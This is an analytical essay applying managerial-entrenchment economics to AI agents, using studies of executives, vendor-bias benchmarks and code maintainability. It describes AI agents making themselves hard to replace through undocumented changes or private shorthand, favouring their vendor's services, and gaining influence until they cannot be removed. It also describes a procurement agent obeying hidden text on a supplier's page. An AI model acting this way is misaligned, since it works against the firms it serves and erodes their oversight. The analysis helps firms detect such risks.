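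A vendor that owns no part of its customer is in this position to the extent that it can influence the customer's spending. An AI model is in this position only if it gains something from the gap. If it gains nothing, f′ is also zero, and the whole expression is the same at every level of investment. An incumbent with neither shares nor rents therefore has no reason to waste money or to avoid wasting it, so the 1989 model can't be used to predict what it will do. The executive on a fixed salary is different because he owns shares, so he stops at $100 million.

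The prediction has to come from the model's training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that economists see giving people property rights as a way of deciding what they will be rewarded for. Giving an AI "property rights" would then mean training it with a reward function, the score that training teaches a system to raise, tied to the final value of the activity it takes part in. The counterpart of *s* is therefore the weight that training leads the agent to put on the firm's interests. An agent that cared only about those interests would invest $100 million, like the founder who owns the whole company.

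A reward function is an imperfect substitute for shares because it contains only what its designers thought of and could measure, while shares rise and fall with the company's value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research showing that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can damage work on a task that isn't. An employer can easily count the customer requests an agent has closed, but it is much harder to score whether the agent left records that somebody else could use, which keep handover cost low. A board can also grant its chief executive more shares, but an employer has less control over an agent's rewards, because the vendor does most of the model's training and does it for all its customers at once.

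### When a better model arrives

The railroad's chief executive was better than any available successor. An AI model may keep that advantage only briefly. Rauba and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI models could complete tasks on their own that take a person about five hours, up from about half an hour a year earlier, and models have since gone beyond that.

Suppose a firm has spent $190 million on systems built around a model with an ability of 10, and a new model comes out that has an ability of 12 on those same systems. The systems will earn $276 million with the old model and $331 million with the new one. The new model's lead of about $55 million is the same as the old model's lead over an alternative with an ability of 8. The $190 million is already spent whichever model the firm uses, so it no longer protects the incumbent.

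The firm should keep the incumbent model only if handover costs more than $55 million. If handover costs $40 million, the firm gains $15 million by switching, but if it costs $60 million, the firm is right to keep the weaker model. A manager's leniency has the same effect as a higher handover cost, so a manager who tolerates a $20 million shortfall will keep the old model whenever handover costs more than $35 million.

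More investment of the same kind would widen the new model's lead over the incumbent, from $40 million with $100 million of systems to $79 million with $392 million, because a more able successor gets more out of every asset. An overtaken manager would look for another business to run, but an AI incumbent could be protected more simply, by work that is expensive to transfer. If the agent has left 10,000 undocumented adjustments across the firm's systems and each costs $6,000 to work out and rebuild, handover costs $60 million and the old model stays. The example of the secretary's unreadable files therefore applies better to AI agents than that of the railroad's track.

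The example gives the new model an ability of 12 on the systems the firm already has, which may be too high. Suppose it would reach 12 only on systems designed for it, and only 9 on the existing ones. It would then earn $248 million on the existing systems, against the old model's $276 million. The firm could instead replace those systems by spending another $144 million, the best amount for a model of that ability, but the new ones would earn $288 million, leaving $144 million after the new spending. The firm therefore does better to keep the old model, even though it would choose the new one if it were starting from nothing. Public benchmark scores are a better guide to a model's ability on fresh tasks than to its ability on systems built for another model. The later discussion of measuring the cost of replacement covers what firms have found when they tried to switch.

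### Copies, small commitments and logs

A chief executive works for one company, while copies of the same AI model work for thousands. This should weaken the vendor's bargaining power over any one customer, because a vendor with a public price list doesn't negotiate with each firm based on how much that firm would lose by replacing its agent. Customers can also learn from one another's bad experiences, much as employers in Fama's labour market learn about a manager. But the vendor's decisions affect all of its customers, and a firm may have to replace its agent at a time it didn't choose because the vendor has changed or withdrawn the model.

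Reliance on the agent can also make the alternative worse. If the best alternative is the firm's own staff, a_alt falls as they forget how to do the work or leave. Spinellis compares this with the Boeing 787, for which Boeing handed major sections to suppliers around the world and expected them to deliver complete assemblies. The programme finished nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, partly because Boeing had given up much of the knowledge it needed to find and fix problems. The replacement gap then grows even if the supplier does nothing to widen it.

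Directors usually see an acquisition before it happens, but nobody reviews each of the thousands of changes an agent can make in the time a person needs to make one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a manufacturer that lets an agent reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees an order. One supplier's catalogue page contains inconspicuous text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. No single order would have caught a director's attention. The supplier gained, while the agent and its vendor did not, so an AI agent can also help to entrench an outsider.

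A firm that has kept its agent's logs can give a new model the same tasks and compare the results before it commits. This is a large advantage over the railroad's board, because directors can't rerun last year under a different chief executive and instead compare the current one's results with those of other companies in the industry. Testing the new model makes the firm's estimate of a_alt less of a guess and closer to a measurement.

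A replay still has limits. Lawrence notes that most systems record which program called which, but nobody designs them so that someone else can understand them six months later. He also distinguishes predictions that leave the world unchanged from systems that people react to once they are running. A new model might answer last month's customers as well as the old one did, but do worse next month because customers behave differently towards it.

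### Does agency theory apply to AI at all?

The 1989 model belongs to agency theory, the study of the conflicts that Jensen and Meckling described. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about AI from this theory. One well-known exchange concerned a much bigger danger than a firm stuck with an outdated agent. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AI systems that seek to expand their own influence. Early on they use the same tactics as the railroad's chief executive, gaining influence by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by making money for their owners or giving advice that leads people to consult them more often. Eventually so much depends on them that people can't get rid of them.

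Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this does not fit the large economic literature on the subject. Economists usually assume that people hired to act for others are perfectly rational, and in that sense as clever as possible, and still find modest rents and losses. Hanson thinks it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the work delegated. He suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom would do better with more capable advisers. In his view, those who think AI is radically different have to argue for that.

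Hanson also lists conditions that make these relationships harder, such as hidden information, noisy results, coordination among those hired, and how unique they are. Manager-specific investment creates this uniqueness. Modest rents can also come with much larger losses, as happened when the railroad overspent.

The young monarch has a precedent in Edward V of England, who was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III. Adult rulers have lost their thrones to advisers too, so the case doesn't prove that cleverer advisers are more dangerous. But it draws attention to the assumption in most agency models that courts or other institutions will enforce the contract. A firm with an AI agent in its accounts department can usually rely on that enforcement, since it can sue the vendor and delete the agent. The assumption is much weaker for the systems Christiano describes,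 which might outmatch anyone who tried to restrain them.

Agency models are also brittle. Small changes in who knows what, or in how reliably effort leads to results, can reverse their conclusions, as they did in the models of project length by Sridharan and by Noe and Rebello. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and very few include a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. They therefore don't cover a firm that never imagined its AI agent might rewrite the customer records in its own format. The modest losses found in this literature are weak evidence that losses from AI will be modest. But every economic theory rests on simplifications, so these limits are a better reason to build new models than to ignore the old ones. Shleifer and Vishny's model is also less vulnerable to these objections than most, because its board may have no idea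 what the right investment is.

Rauba and colleagues want researchers to use agency theory directly, arguing that it applies wherever an AI agent has information its principal can't easily observe and goals that conflict with the principal's. The principal may be a person or another AI agent that hands out subtasks. They illustrate the standard remedy, paying for results, with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the employer expects about $1,433 after paying it.

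The bonus works because the miner wants money. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents, if anything, suit such models better than people do, because training optimises them for an objective. But a system trained to score well on an objective may not pursue it in every situation, and the evidence they cite that models have goals of their own comes largely from simulations.

Kolt uses both agency theory and agency law, the common-law rules for people who act on behalf of others, but doubts that incentives will work well on AI agents. They arguably have no self-interest, and building it in would create the conflict that the law tries to prevent. Kolt also thinks the problem is often competence. A bonus wouldn't help, for example, when a customer service agent gives wrong information because it has never met a similar situation. American law also doesn't currently treat computer programs as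 legal agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, classes programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Darapaneni and colleagues go further, holding that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", so incentive pay "has no purchase". Losses still arise because nobody can fully specify an objective, and because the principal sees the agent's results but not the information it acts on or the steps it takes. The remaining remedies are monitoring and limits built into the agent. This account fits the manufacturer's forty overpriced orders well, since they can be explained without a motive.

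*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) defends a limited role for incentives, subject to three conditions. The reward must be a definite quantity that the agent can observe before acting, such as a budget or a permission. It must depend on a verified result, because an agent rewarded on its own word would always report success. And it must change what the agent can do or gain at its next decision. A promise of reward in the instructions meets none of these conditions, although it may still affect behaviour because of patterns the model learned in training. A budget that grows after verified successes can meet all three, but part of its effect comes from allowing the agent to do more, so it is as much a limit on authority as a form of pay.

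The dispute matters less if the incumbent is an employee or a vendor, since both respond to money. *Teaming Up with AI* recommends contracts that pay for outcomes, which would stop a vendor from profiting from unnecessary tokens. The vendor could still profit from the replacement gap by raising its price per finished task once the customer finds it too expensive to leave.

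## Telling an entrenching investment from a useful one

How much a vendor can raise its price depends on what the customer has already built around its product, and much of that was probably worth building. The railroad's first $100 million of track made its chief executive harder to replace, but it was still the best use of the money. A firm that turned down every project suited to its incumbent would lose most of the benefit of having a good incumbent. It needs a way to tell which investments that protect the incumbent are still worth making.

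### Three conditions

Shleifer and Vishny's model implies that an investment entrenches the incumbent at the principal's expense when three conditions hold together. The asset is worth more under the incumbent than under the alternative, which widens the replacement gap. The investment is hard to reverse, so a successor can't sell the asset and get the money back. And the firm would do better to invest less or to invest in something else.

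For a single project, let *k* be the cost, v_inc what the project is worth under the incumbent, v_alt what it is worth under the alternative, and *r* its resale price. A successor would either use the asset or sell it, whichever brought in more, so the project widens the gap by

v_inc − max(v_alt, r)

The firm is overspending if v_inc − k is less than the gain from the best other use of the money, which may be paying it out to shareholders. The gap would narrow if the firm could resell a losing project for what it cost, as it would for the railroad if a successor could sell surplus track at cost.

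It helps to apply the conditions to the parts of a project as well as to the whole. The $190 million of track earned $276 million under the chief executive, so a board that looked at it as one project would approve it. But the first $100 million earned $200 million, against $160 million under the alternative manager, a gap of $40 million. The next $90 million earned only $76 million, against $61 million under the alternative, so it lost $14 million and widened the gap by another $15 million. Because the sensible part of the project widened the gap more than the wasteful part did, a board can't find the bad spending by looking for whatever most increases its dependence on the incumbent.

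Spending can be wasteful without entrenching anybody. Shleifer and Vishny distinguish manager-specific investments from pet projects, which please the manager but do not protect him. A company jet is a pet project, since any successor could fly in it or sell it. Shareholders can stop that waste by dismissing the executive who bought the jet, but dismissing one who made manager-specific investments can leave them worse off.

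Directors will usually find it easier to see that a project has made them dependent on the incumbent manager than to judge whether it was worth the money. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a rational budgeting system would allow for managers' tendency to propose too many projects that suit themselves. The costs of a proposal that benefits its proposer therefore deserve a closer look, though the benefit is no reason to refuse it. The later discussion of spending limits covers the cruder rules firms use when they can't make this judgement.

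### Buyers' share prices and executives' jobs

Researchers can't observe what a railroad would have earned under a chief executive it never hired. Studies of executives who died suddenly come closest to showing this, and the next section covers them. Other researchers have looked for side effects of entrenchment in share prices, pay and the timing of investment. Their evidence is fairly good that some managers overspend, but weaker that overspending keeps them in their jobs.

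Acquisitions are convenient to study because the buyer's share price moves when it announces a deal, which gives a rough measure of whether investors think it is overspending. In *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) examined 326 acquisitions in the United States between 1975 and 1987. Returns to the buyer's shareholders were systematically lower, and mostly negative, when the buyer was diversifying, when it was buying a fast-growing company, or when its managers had performed poorly before the deal.

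The results for poor performers and for diversification fit the 1989 model, in which a threatened manager overpays for a new line of business. The result for fast-growing targets is weaker evidence for the model, because a manager who enjoys running something bigger would also overpay for growth. The result for poor performers has another possible explanation, since people who run a company badly may also buy companies badly. A falling share price shows that investors disliked the deal, but not that the manager became harder to replace.

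The market for companies has also changed since 1987. In *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns*, Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov (2023) found that buyers' average returns have stayed roughly constant for four decades. After allowing for changes in which companies do the buying, they found that the component of returns common to all buyers has risen by five percentage points since the 1980s, while the component specific to each buyer has fallen by enough to offset it. They attribute the change to the gains that particular buyers can make from particular targets, not to entrenchment. The 1990 study is therefore good evidence about the managers of its time, but a board today shouldn't assume that the same three kinds of deal still do worst.

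Evidence about job security is more limited. *Building an Empire*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, describes preliminary results in which chief executives who made acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs than those who didn't, after controlling for other aspects of performance. It also reports that of 131 managers who made acquisitions, 41 percent gained one or more seats on boards of directors and 19 percent lost one or more. Of 215 who made none, 27 percent gained seats and 31 percent lost them.

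This is what one would expect if acquisitions entrench managers, but the causation could run the other way, since a board is more likely to approve acquisitions by a chief executive it already trusts. The board seats suggest that dealmaking raised managers' standing with other companies in these data, so the labour market, which Fama expected to discipline managers, if anything rewarded them for it. But a manager with better offers elsewhere has less need to make himself irreplaceable in his current job, which is a separate difficulty for the entrenchment explanation.

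### Pay, tenure and personal style

If managers entrench themselves to raise their pay, entrenched managers should earn more. Rose and Shepard (1997), in *Firm Diversification and CEO Compensation*, found that between 1985 and 1990, chief executives who ran two lines of business averaged 13 percent more in salary and bonus than those who ran a single business of similar size. Entrenchment could explain the premium, but so could ability, because a diversified company is harder to manage and may need a better chief executive.

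Tenure helps to separate the two explanations. A manager needs time to make himself hard to replace, so a premium due to entrenchment should be larger for those who have held the job longer. Rose and Shepard found that the premium did not vary with tenure, and concluded that the data were more consistent with ability. This is the clearest result against the theory among these studies, but it counts mostly against the idea that managers diversify to get a raise. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they diversify to avoid dismissal, because their reward is then keeping the job. A comparison of salaries and bonuses would not show that reward, or the perks and freedom of action that the 1989 model counts as pay.

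Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, found that companies dispose of fewer assets and invest more as a chief executive's time in office goes on. Assets and employment therefore grow in a cycle that begins again with each new chief executive. The swings in the investment rate are of the same order of magnitude as those caused by the business cycle or by difficulty in raising money. This pattern could arise without a conflict of interest, since boards often appoint a new chief executive to clear up a mess, and an experienced one knows better where to invest. But the results of several tests by Pan and colleagues generally favoured a conflict of interest. As a chief executive gained control over the board, the company invested more and the quality of its investments fell.

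That last finding supports the claim about overspending, but it doesn't show whether the spending or the power came first. In Shleifer and Vishny's account, a manager invests to gain power over the board. The pattern would look the same if he gained power another way, perhaps by choosing new directors, and then spent as he liked. The growth in employment also fits an empire-builder slightly better than an entrencher, because a successor can dismiss the extra staff. But the hiring may simply follow from building more plants, which need people to run them.

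Even a manager who always expands what he is good at may be doing what the board wants. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, found that managers carry their habits from one employer to the next. They used records from 1969 to 1999 to follow just over 500 top managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. Once they accounted for the characteristics of the company, the manager's identity explained, on average, more than four additional percentage points of the variation in company policies. It mattered most for decisions such as acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting.

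Bertrand and Schoar offer two readings. Managers may impose their habits on companies that control them poorly, leaving some companies with bad strategies. Or a board that wants to grow by acquisition may deliberately hire somebody who likes making acquisitions. They did not set out to decide between these, but they found that managers associated with better performance earned more and were more likely to work for well-governed companies, which suggests that at least some boards choose well. The fact that a project suits the manager's habits therefore doesn't show whether it is worth the money, and somebody still has to work that out.

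Habits are much easier to study in AI models than in executives. A researcher can give a dozen models the same task in one afternoon, whereas Bertrand and Schoar had to rely on managers changing jobs and could not give two of them the same company to run.

### When a model recommends its own vendor

An AI agent that writes software regularly has to choose which outside services a program will use, for example to store files, translate text or pass messages between systems. Many companies that sell models also sell such services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VIBench to test whether large language models (LLMs) tend to choose their own vendor's services. It has 20 programming scenarios, and in each of them several vendors offer a comparable service.

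Catal and colleagues tested 13 models. Ten had links to one of five groups of services, those of Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, and Microsoft with its partner OpenAI. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such link and provided a baseline. A model may pick a service only because it is popular, so the researchers measured how much more often a model chose its own vendor than the three unaffiliated models chose that vendor. If a model picked its vendor 60 percent of the time and the unaffiliated models picked that vendor 45 percent of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

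One scenario involved passing messages between programs. Amazon's models used Amazon's service, and every other model used Google's. Amazon's models therefore showed bias there, but Google's did not, because models with no link to Google made the same choice.

When the models answered a single prompt without using tools, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their own vendor. The largest was 18.8 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Seven of the ten could also work as agents, and each built programs of ten files. All seven favoured their own vendor in the files that matched the earlier tasks, and six showed a significantly larger bias than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 39.2 points and Nova Pro 30.8. On single prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the unaffiliated models did,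 but as an agent it favoured Google by 16.3 points.

A firm can't rely on model documentation for the competing services to reduce its agents' bias. Showing the documentation reduced the bias in some cases, from 51.0 to 10.6 points for Nova Pro and from 22.8 to 13.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

Agents also tended to keep their early choice of vendor for unrelated work. Each ten-file program included four files that did such work. In the messaging program, these files summarised text, checked it for unsafe content, translated it and stored documents. The messaging service didn't require the agent to use the same vendor for these jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file in 75.6 percent of its runs, and in those runs it used Google for 90.3 percent of the unrelated work. For GPT-5.4 Mini the two figures were 40.9 and 79.3 percent.

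The 90.3 percent does not show that the first choice influenced the later ones, because a model with a general preference for Google would choose it in both the first file and the seventh anyway. Testing for influence would require forcing the first choice and observing the later ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus provides slightly better evidence of influence. It chose Alibaba first in only 4.5 percent of its runs, but in those runs it kept to Alibaba for 77.8 percent of the unrelated work. However, this is only about nine runs out of 200. An agent that keeps to one vendor may also help the firm, since the staff then have a single account, bill and set of passwords to look after.

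By the three conditions, the bias that Catal and colleagues found makes a vendor harder to replace, but it doesn't necessarily make a model harder to replace. A program that sends messages through Google's service runs the same way no matter who wrote it, and a competitor's model can maintain it. Dependence on the vendor is harder to reverse when many files use its services than when only one does.

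VIBench can't show whether firms are overspending. Catal and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which vendors offered comparable services, so a firm may lose nothing by accepting the agent's choice until the vendor raises its prices or a competitor offers something better. They also say they measured the choices in the code, not the reasons for them, so the results aren't evidence of intent. A model might favour its vendor because its training included more of that vendor's documentation. Some of the tested models and company partnerships are already out of date, so a firm would do better to repeat the comparison on its own agent than to rely on these percentages.

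### Code that is worse for everybody

Agents can also leave behind work that is hard to build on, even if it doesn't tie the firm to anyone. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method they call CodeThread. They started from existing benchmarks in which a model has to fix or extend real software. They removed the body of each relevant function, kept its declaration, and had an agent write a new body. The agent's version had to pass the same tests of existing behaviour as the human original. An agent then attempted the benchmark problem twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent's.

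Patel and colleagues did this with four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the model solved fewer problems when it started from agent-written code. In the other four, it solved as many or more. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long tasks from professional software. Some of these results are based on very few problems. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench amounts to two problems, because the four models had only 16 FeatBench problems in common.

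The model that struggled with the agent's code was the same model that had written it, so this result doesn't show that agents make themselves hard to replace. The secretary's filing system protects her because only she can use it easily, but code that its own author finds hard to work with gives the author no such advantage. In the 1989 model, bad code lowers what each unit of ability earns for both the incumbent and the alternative, so the replacement gap shrinks. The firm loses money but is still free to change AI models.

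To find entrenchment, a researcher would have to hand one model's code to a different model. Let S(Y|X) be the share of problems that model Y solves when it builds on code by X, and let H stand for human code. The entrenching effect of X's code is then

[S(X|X) − S(Y|X)] − [S(X|H) − S(Y|H)]

The entrenching effect of model X's code is how much bigger X's lead over model Y is on that code than on human code. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM 4.7 solved 45.2 percent of the problems starting from human code and 32.0 percent starting from its own. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 46.3 percent starting from human code, but its score starting from GLM's code is missing. If that score were 33.1 percent, both models would have lost the same amount, so the effect would be zero and GLM's code would be bad but not entrenching. If it were 20 percent, GLM would go from trailing Claude by about 1 point on human code to leading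 by 12 on its own, and the code would be entrenching.

CodeThread does not provide that figure. Patel and colleagues compared humans working on human code, agents on human code and agents on agent code, but they never gave one model's code to another. They also left out humans working on agent code, because that would have required recruiting many developers. CodeThread is therefore evidence of waste, but it does not settle the question of entrenchment. A firm's own agent may also have an advantage that would not show up in the code, such as notes explaining its odd choices. The next section covers experiments that did include a handover.

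The firm would not have spotted the problem from the usual measures of code quality. Patel and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and found that standard complexity scores mostly did not predict which one. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the program handled bad input or errors, for instance by quietly filling in a default value where the human version would have stopped with an error. Such changes raised the odds that the human starting point was the successful one by a factor of 1.83. They rarely disappeared in the second round of work, although an AI judge traced the failure directly to them in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

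Records from real projects suggest a milder problem. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked, for at least six months, 508 files written by agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 popular public projects. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often as the files written by people, and the difference narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7 percent of later changes to the agents' files and 16.8 percent of later changes to the others.

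People made 83 percent of those later changes to the agents' files, so the projects were evidently able to work on the files without the agents that wrote them, which counts against entrenchment. Agents did make a larger share of the changes to agent-written files (17 percent) than to human-written ones (7 percent), but this could mean that the same developers kept using the same tools. Sawada and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the low number of changes. Developers may leave a file alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they don't understand it well enough to change it. If they don't understand it, the firm may mistake the lack of changes for good quality until it needs to change the file.

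### Classifying one proposal

A firm can turn the three conditions into a short procedure for a proposed investment.

1. Decide whose replacement is at issue, whether the model, its vendor or the employee who directs the agent.
2. Split the proposal into parts that the firm could approve separately.
3. For each part, get at least one other design from somebody who gains nothing from the original.
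4. Estimate what each design costs to build and run, and what it would cost to move to the best alternative later.
5. Add the moving cost in proportion to the chance of a move, and compare the totals.

A proposed design is an entrenching investment if it ties the firm to the incumbent more closely than another design would and also costs more in total. If it costs more without tying the firm to anybody, it is waste. If it ties the firm to the incumbent but is still the cheapest, the firm should go ahead with it.

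Suppose an online retailer uses a coding agent from a vendor that also sells cloud services. The retailer's shop, warehouse and billing programs need to exchange messages about orders, so the agent proposes a queue, a service that holds each message until the other programs have collected it. It recommends its own vendor's queue, with 40 files calling it directly. The retailer asks an engineer and an unaffiliated model for alternatives and gets two. One is to use the same queue but have every file call it through a single module, so that only the module would need rewriting if the retailer switched queues. The other is to run an open-source queue on the retailer's own machines. The figures below are invented and cover three years.

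| $ thousands | Vendor's queue, called directly | Vendor's queue, through one module | Open-source queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| Run | 240 | 240 | 330 |
| Total if the retailer stays | 300 | 320 | 450 |
| Cost of moving to another vendor | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| Total with a 30% chance of moving | 360 | 335 | 459 |

The agent's direct design is the cheapest of the three if the chance that the retailer leaves the vendor is below about 13 percent, and the retailer would then be right to accept the dependence. At a 30 percent chance, the design costs $25,000 more than the module and ties the retailer much more closely to the vendor, so it counts as entrenching. The retailer should still buy the vendor's queue, because the open-source version, though it gives the most freedom, costs far more than that freedom is worth.

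The module also limits how much the vendor can raise its price, which the table doesn't show. A vendor that knows its customer would lose $200,000 by leaving can raise its price by almost that much before the customer goes. With the module, the limit is nearer $50,000. The moving costs are the least certain numbers in the table, and the retailer shouldn't ask the agent that made the proposal to supply them.

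None of these designs makes the model itself hard to replace, because any capable model can maintain code that calls a queue. A smaller item in the same proposal would make it hard to replace, because the agent proposes to record the rules for late orders in its own shorthand. Writing the rules this way costs as much as writing them in plain English, and if the retailer switched models, staff would spend $40,000 worth of time decoding them in the first month. The retailer gains nothing from the shorthand, so it should refuse it, whatever the agent's reason for suggesting it.

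The agent also proposes to paste the same error-handling code into all 40 files instead of writing it once. Any later correction would then take 40 edits, whether the current model, a new one or an engineer made them. The retailer should refuse this too, but because it is wasteful, not because it is entrenching. The model that wrote the code gains no advantage over a successor.

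## Measuring what replacing the incumbent would cost

The retailer's choice between queues depended on the cost of moving to another vendor, which was the least certain number in its table. Boards have the same difficulty with chief executives. To measure the replacement gap, directors would need to compare the same year under the incumbent and under someone else, but they can observe only one of the two.

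Comparing a company's results before and after it dismisses its chief executive doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement, because boards often act when results are bad and may change the strategy, sell divisions or cut costs at about the same time. If profits then recover, the cause may be the new chief executive, the new strategy or simply the end of a bad patch. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where a company lost its chief executive without anyone deciding that it should.

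### Sudden deaths

When a chief executive dies without warning, investors have to value the company under a successor, and the change in its share price shows what they think shareholders have lost or gained. A loss measured this way is smaller than the replacement gap because the company also stops paying the incumbent. With $100 million of track, the railroad's gap was $40 million and its chief executive's pay was $4 million, so his death would cost the shareholders $36 million, plus the cost of finding a successor and settling her in.

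Johnson and three co-authors published the first study of share price reactions to sudden executive deaths in 1985, covering 53 executives. According to Nguyen and Nielsen's *What death can tell* (2014), the study found that share prices rose when a founder died and fell when a professional manager did. Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, looked for entrenchment directly, reasoning that the price should rise when death removes a manager whom the board could not or would not remove. Age and tenure were each only weakly related to the price change. But prices rose by 6.8 percent in a group selected by tenure of more than ten years and by the company's share returns over the previous three years.

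*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) studies a larger sample of 449 chief executives of American listed companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. It focuses on the 152 who died without any sign of ill health, and leaves out suicides because the company's troubles might have caused them. Share prices fell by an average of 1.7 percent, relative to the market, on the day of the announcement. Over the four days around it the average fall was 1.0 percent, which could be due to chance.

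These averages are small, but some prices rose or fell sharply. In a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 percent over the four days, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 percent. In an ordinary four-day period, both figures were about 6 percent.

| Group | Average share price change over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
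| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Less than 8 years in the job | −3.8% |
| More than 18 years in the job | +2.1% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |

Age mattered mainly in combination with tenure. Among the older half of the chief executives, prices rose by 3.7 percent if the person had held the job for more than 14 years and fell by 0.5 percent otherwise. Jenter and colleagues explain this by entrenchment, since a founder or long-serving manager can keep the job after he has stopped adding value, while a recently appointed chief executive in his late sixties cannot.

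Investors' guesses were fairly accurate. Profitability tended to fall at the companies whose shares had dropped most and to improve at those whose shares had risen most. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

A share price reaction combines the difference in quality between the two managers, the cost of the changeover and the change in pay. Jenter and colleagues found that neither the type and speed of the succession nor the change in pay explained much of the variation in reactions, which suggests that investors were mostly judging quality. But company and executive characteristics together also explained only a small part of it, so a board with a 68-year-old founder can't estimate its own replacement gap from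 the table.

### How much of the gap the manager keeps

Shleifer and Vishny did not estimate f′, the manager's cut of each extra dollar of the replacement gap, but Nguyen and Nielsen came close. They compared the pay of 149 executives who died suddenly between 1991 and 2008 with what each company would normally pay a replacement. If an executive is worth $1 million more to his company than a replacement would be, and takes $650,000 of that in extra pay, his death costs the shareholders only $350,000. From how share price reactions to the deaths varied with extra pay, Nguyen and Nielsen estimated that the average chief executive keeps about 65 percent of the gap, with a confidence interval from 52 to 85 percent.

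The railroad example set f′ at 10 percent. If f′ were 65 percent, a chief executive with 5 percent of the shares would waste about $610 million on a railroad that could have been worth $100 million. No board would allow that, so in practice either something besides their shareholdings restrains managers, or they keep much less than 65 percent. Nguyen and Nielsen report that other economists, using models of the labour market, have estimated the chief executive's share at 2 percent and about 20 percent. At 2 percent, the waste would be about $0.6 million. The model shows which way a manager's incentives push him, but estimates of f′ vary too widely to tell how far.

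Nguyen and Nielsen also estimated that the standard deviation of skill among executives is at most 5.6 percent of a company's value. They call this an upper bound because they attribute every movement in the share price to skill.

### Why a death is not a dismissal

Share prices rose after 42 percent of the executive deaths in Nguyen and Nielsen's sample. If every company had the best available chief executive at a fair price, a chief executive's death would never raise the share price, and Jenter and colleagues regard such rises as a failure of governance. A rise means that either somebody better was available or the incumbent cost the company more than he added to its value.

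A rise in the share price after a manager's death doesn't show that the board should have fired him, because, as Shleifer and Vishny argue, a dismissed manager, unlike a dead one, can take loyal customers with him. In the earlier example, the manager's death made the shareholders $7 million better off, but his dismissal would have cost them $8 million. A board that used the share price reaction to his death to estimate the effect of dismissing him would be wrong by $15 million.

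Switching off an AI agent is more like a manager's death than a resignation, because the agent can't call the firm's customers or go to work for a competitor. But an employee who is the only person able to direct the agent may leave and take that skill to a competitor, and a vendor that stores the agent's notes and settings on its own servers may keep them when the contract ends. The firm therefore has to ask what it would lose with each of them.

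### Chief executives in hospital

When a manager falls ill and later returns, researchers can compare the same company with and without that person. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect.

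Poor company performance might make a chief executive ill, or he might put off treatment until business was slow. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only illnesses that doctors don't attribute to stress, and then only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. They found similar results each time. Ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence from work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

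Most of the Danish companies had nobody new in the job during the absence, so the loss shows how much a firm depends on having its chief executive there, but not how much worse a permanent successor would be. A firm that turned its AI agent off for a week would face the same limitation. The backlog would show how much work the agent does, but another model might clear it just as quickly.

### What boards act as if it costs

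In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) infers the cost of replacing a chief executive from how rarely boards dismiss one. In his model, the board gradually learns how able its chief executive is from the company's profits and other signs, and replaces him when it expects a successor to be better by more than the change would cost. If the board keeps a chief executive whom it expects a successor to outperform by $500 million, it must be acting as if replacing him costs at least that much.

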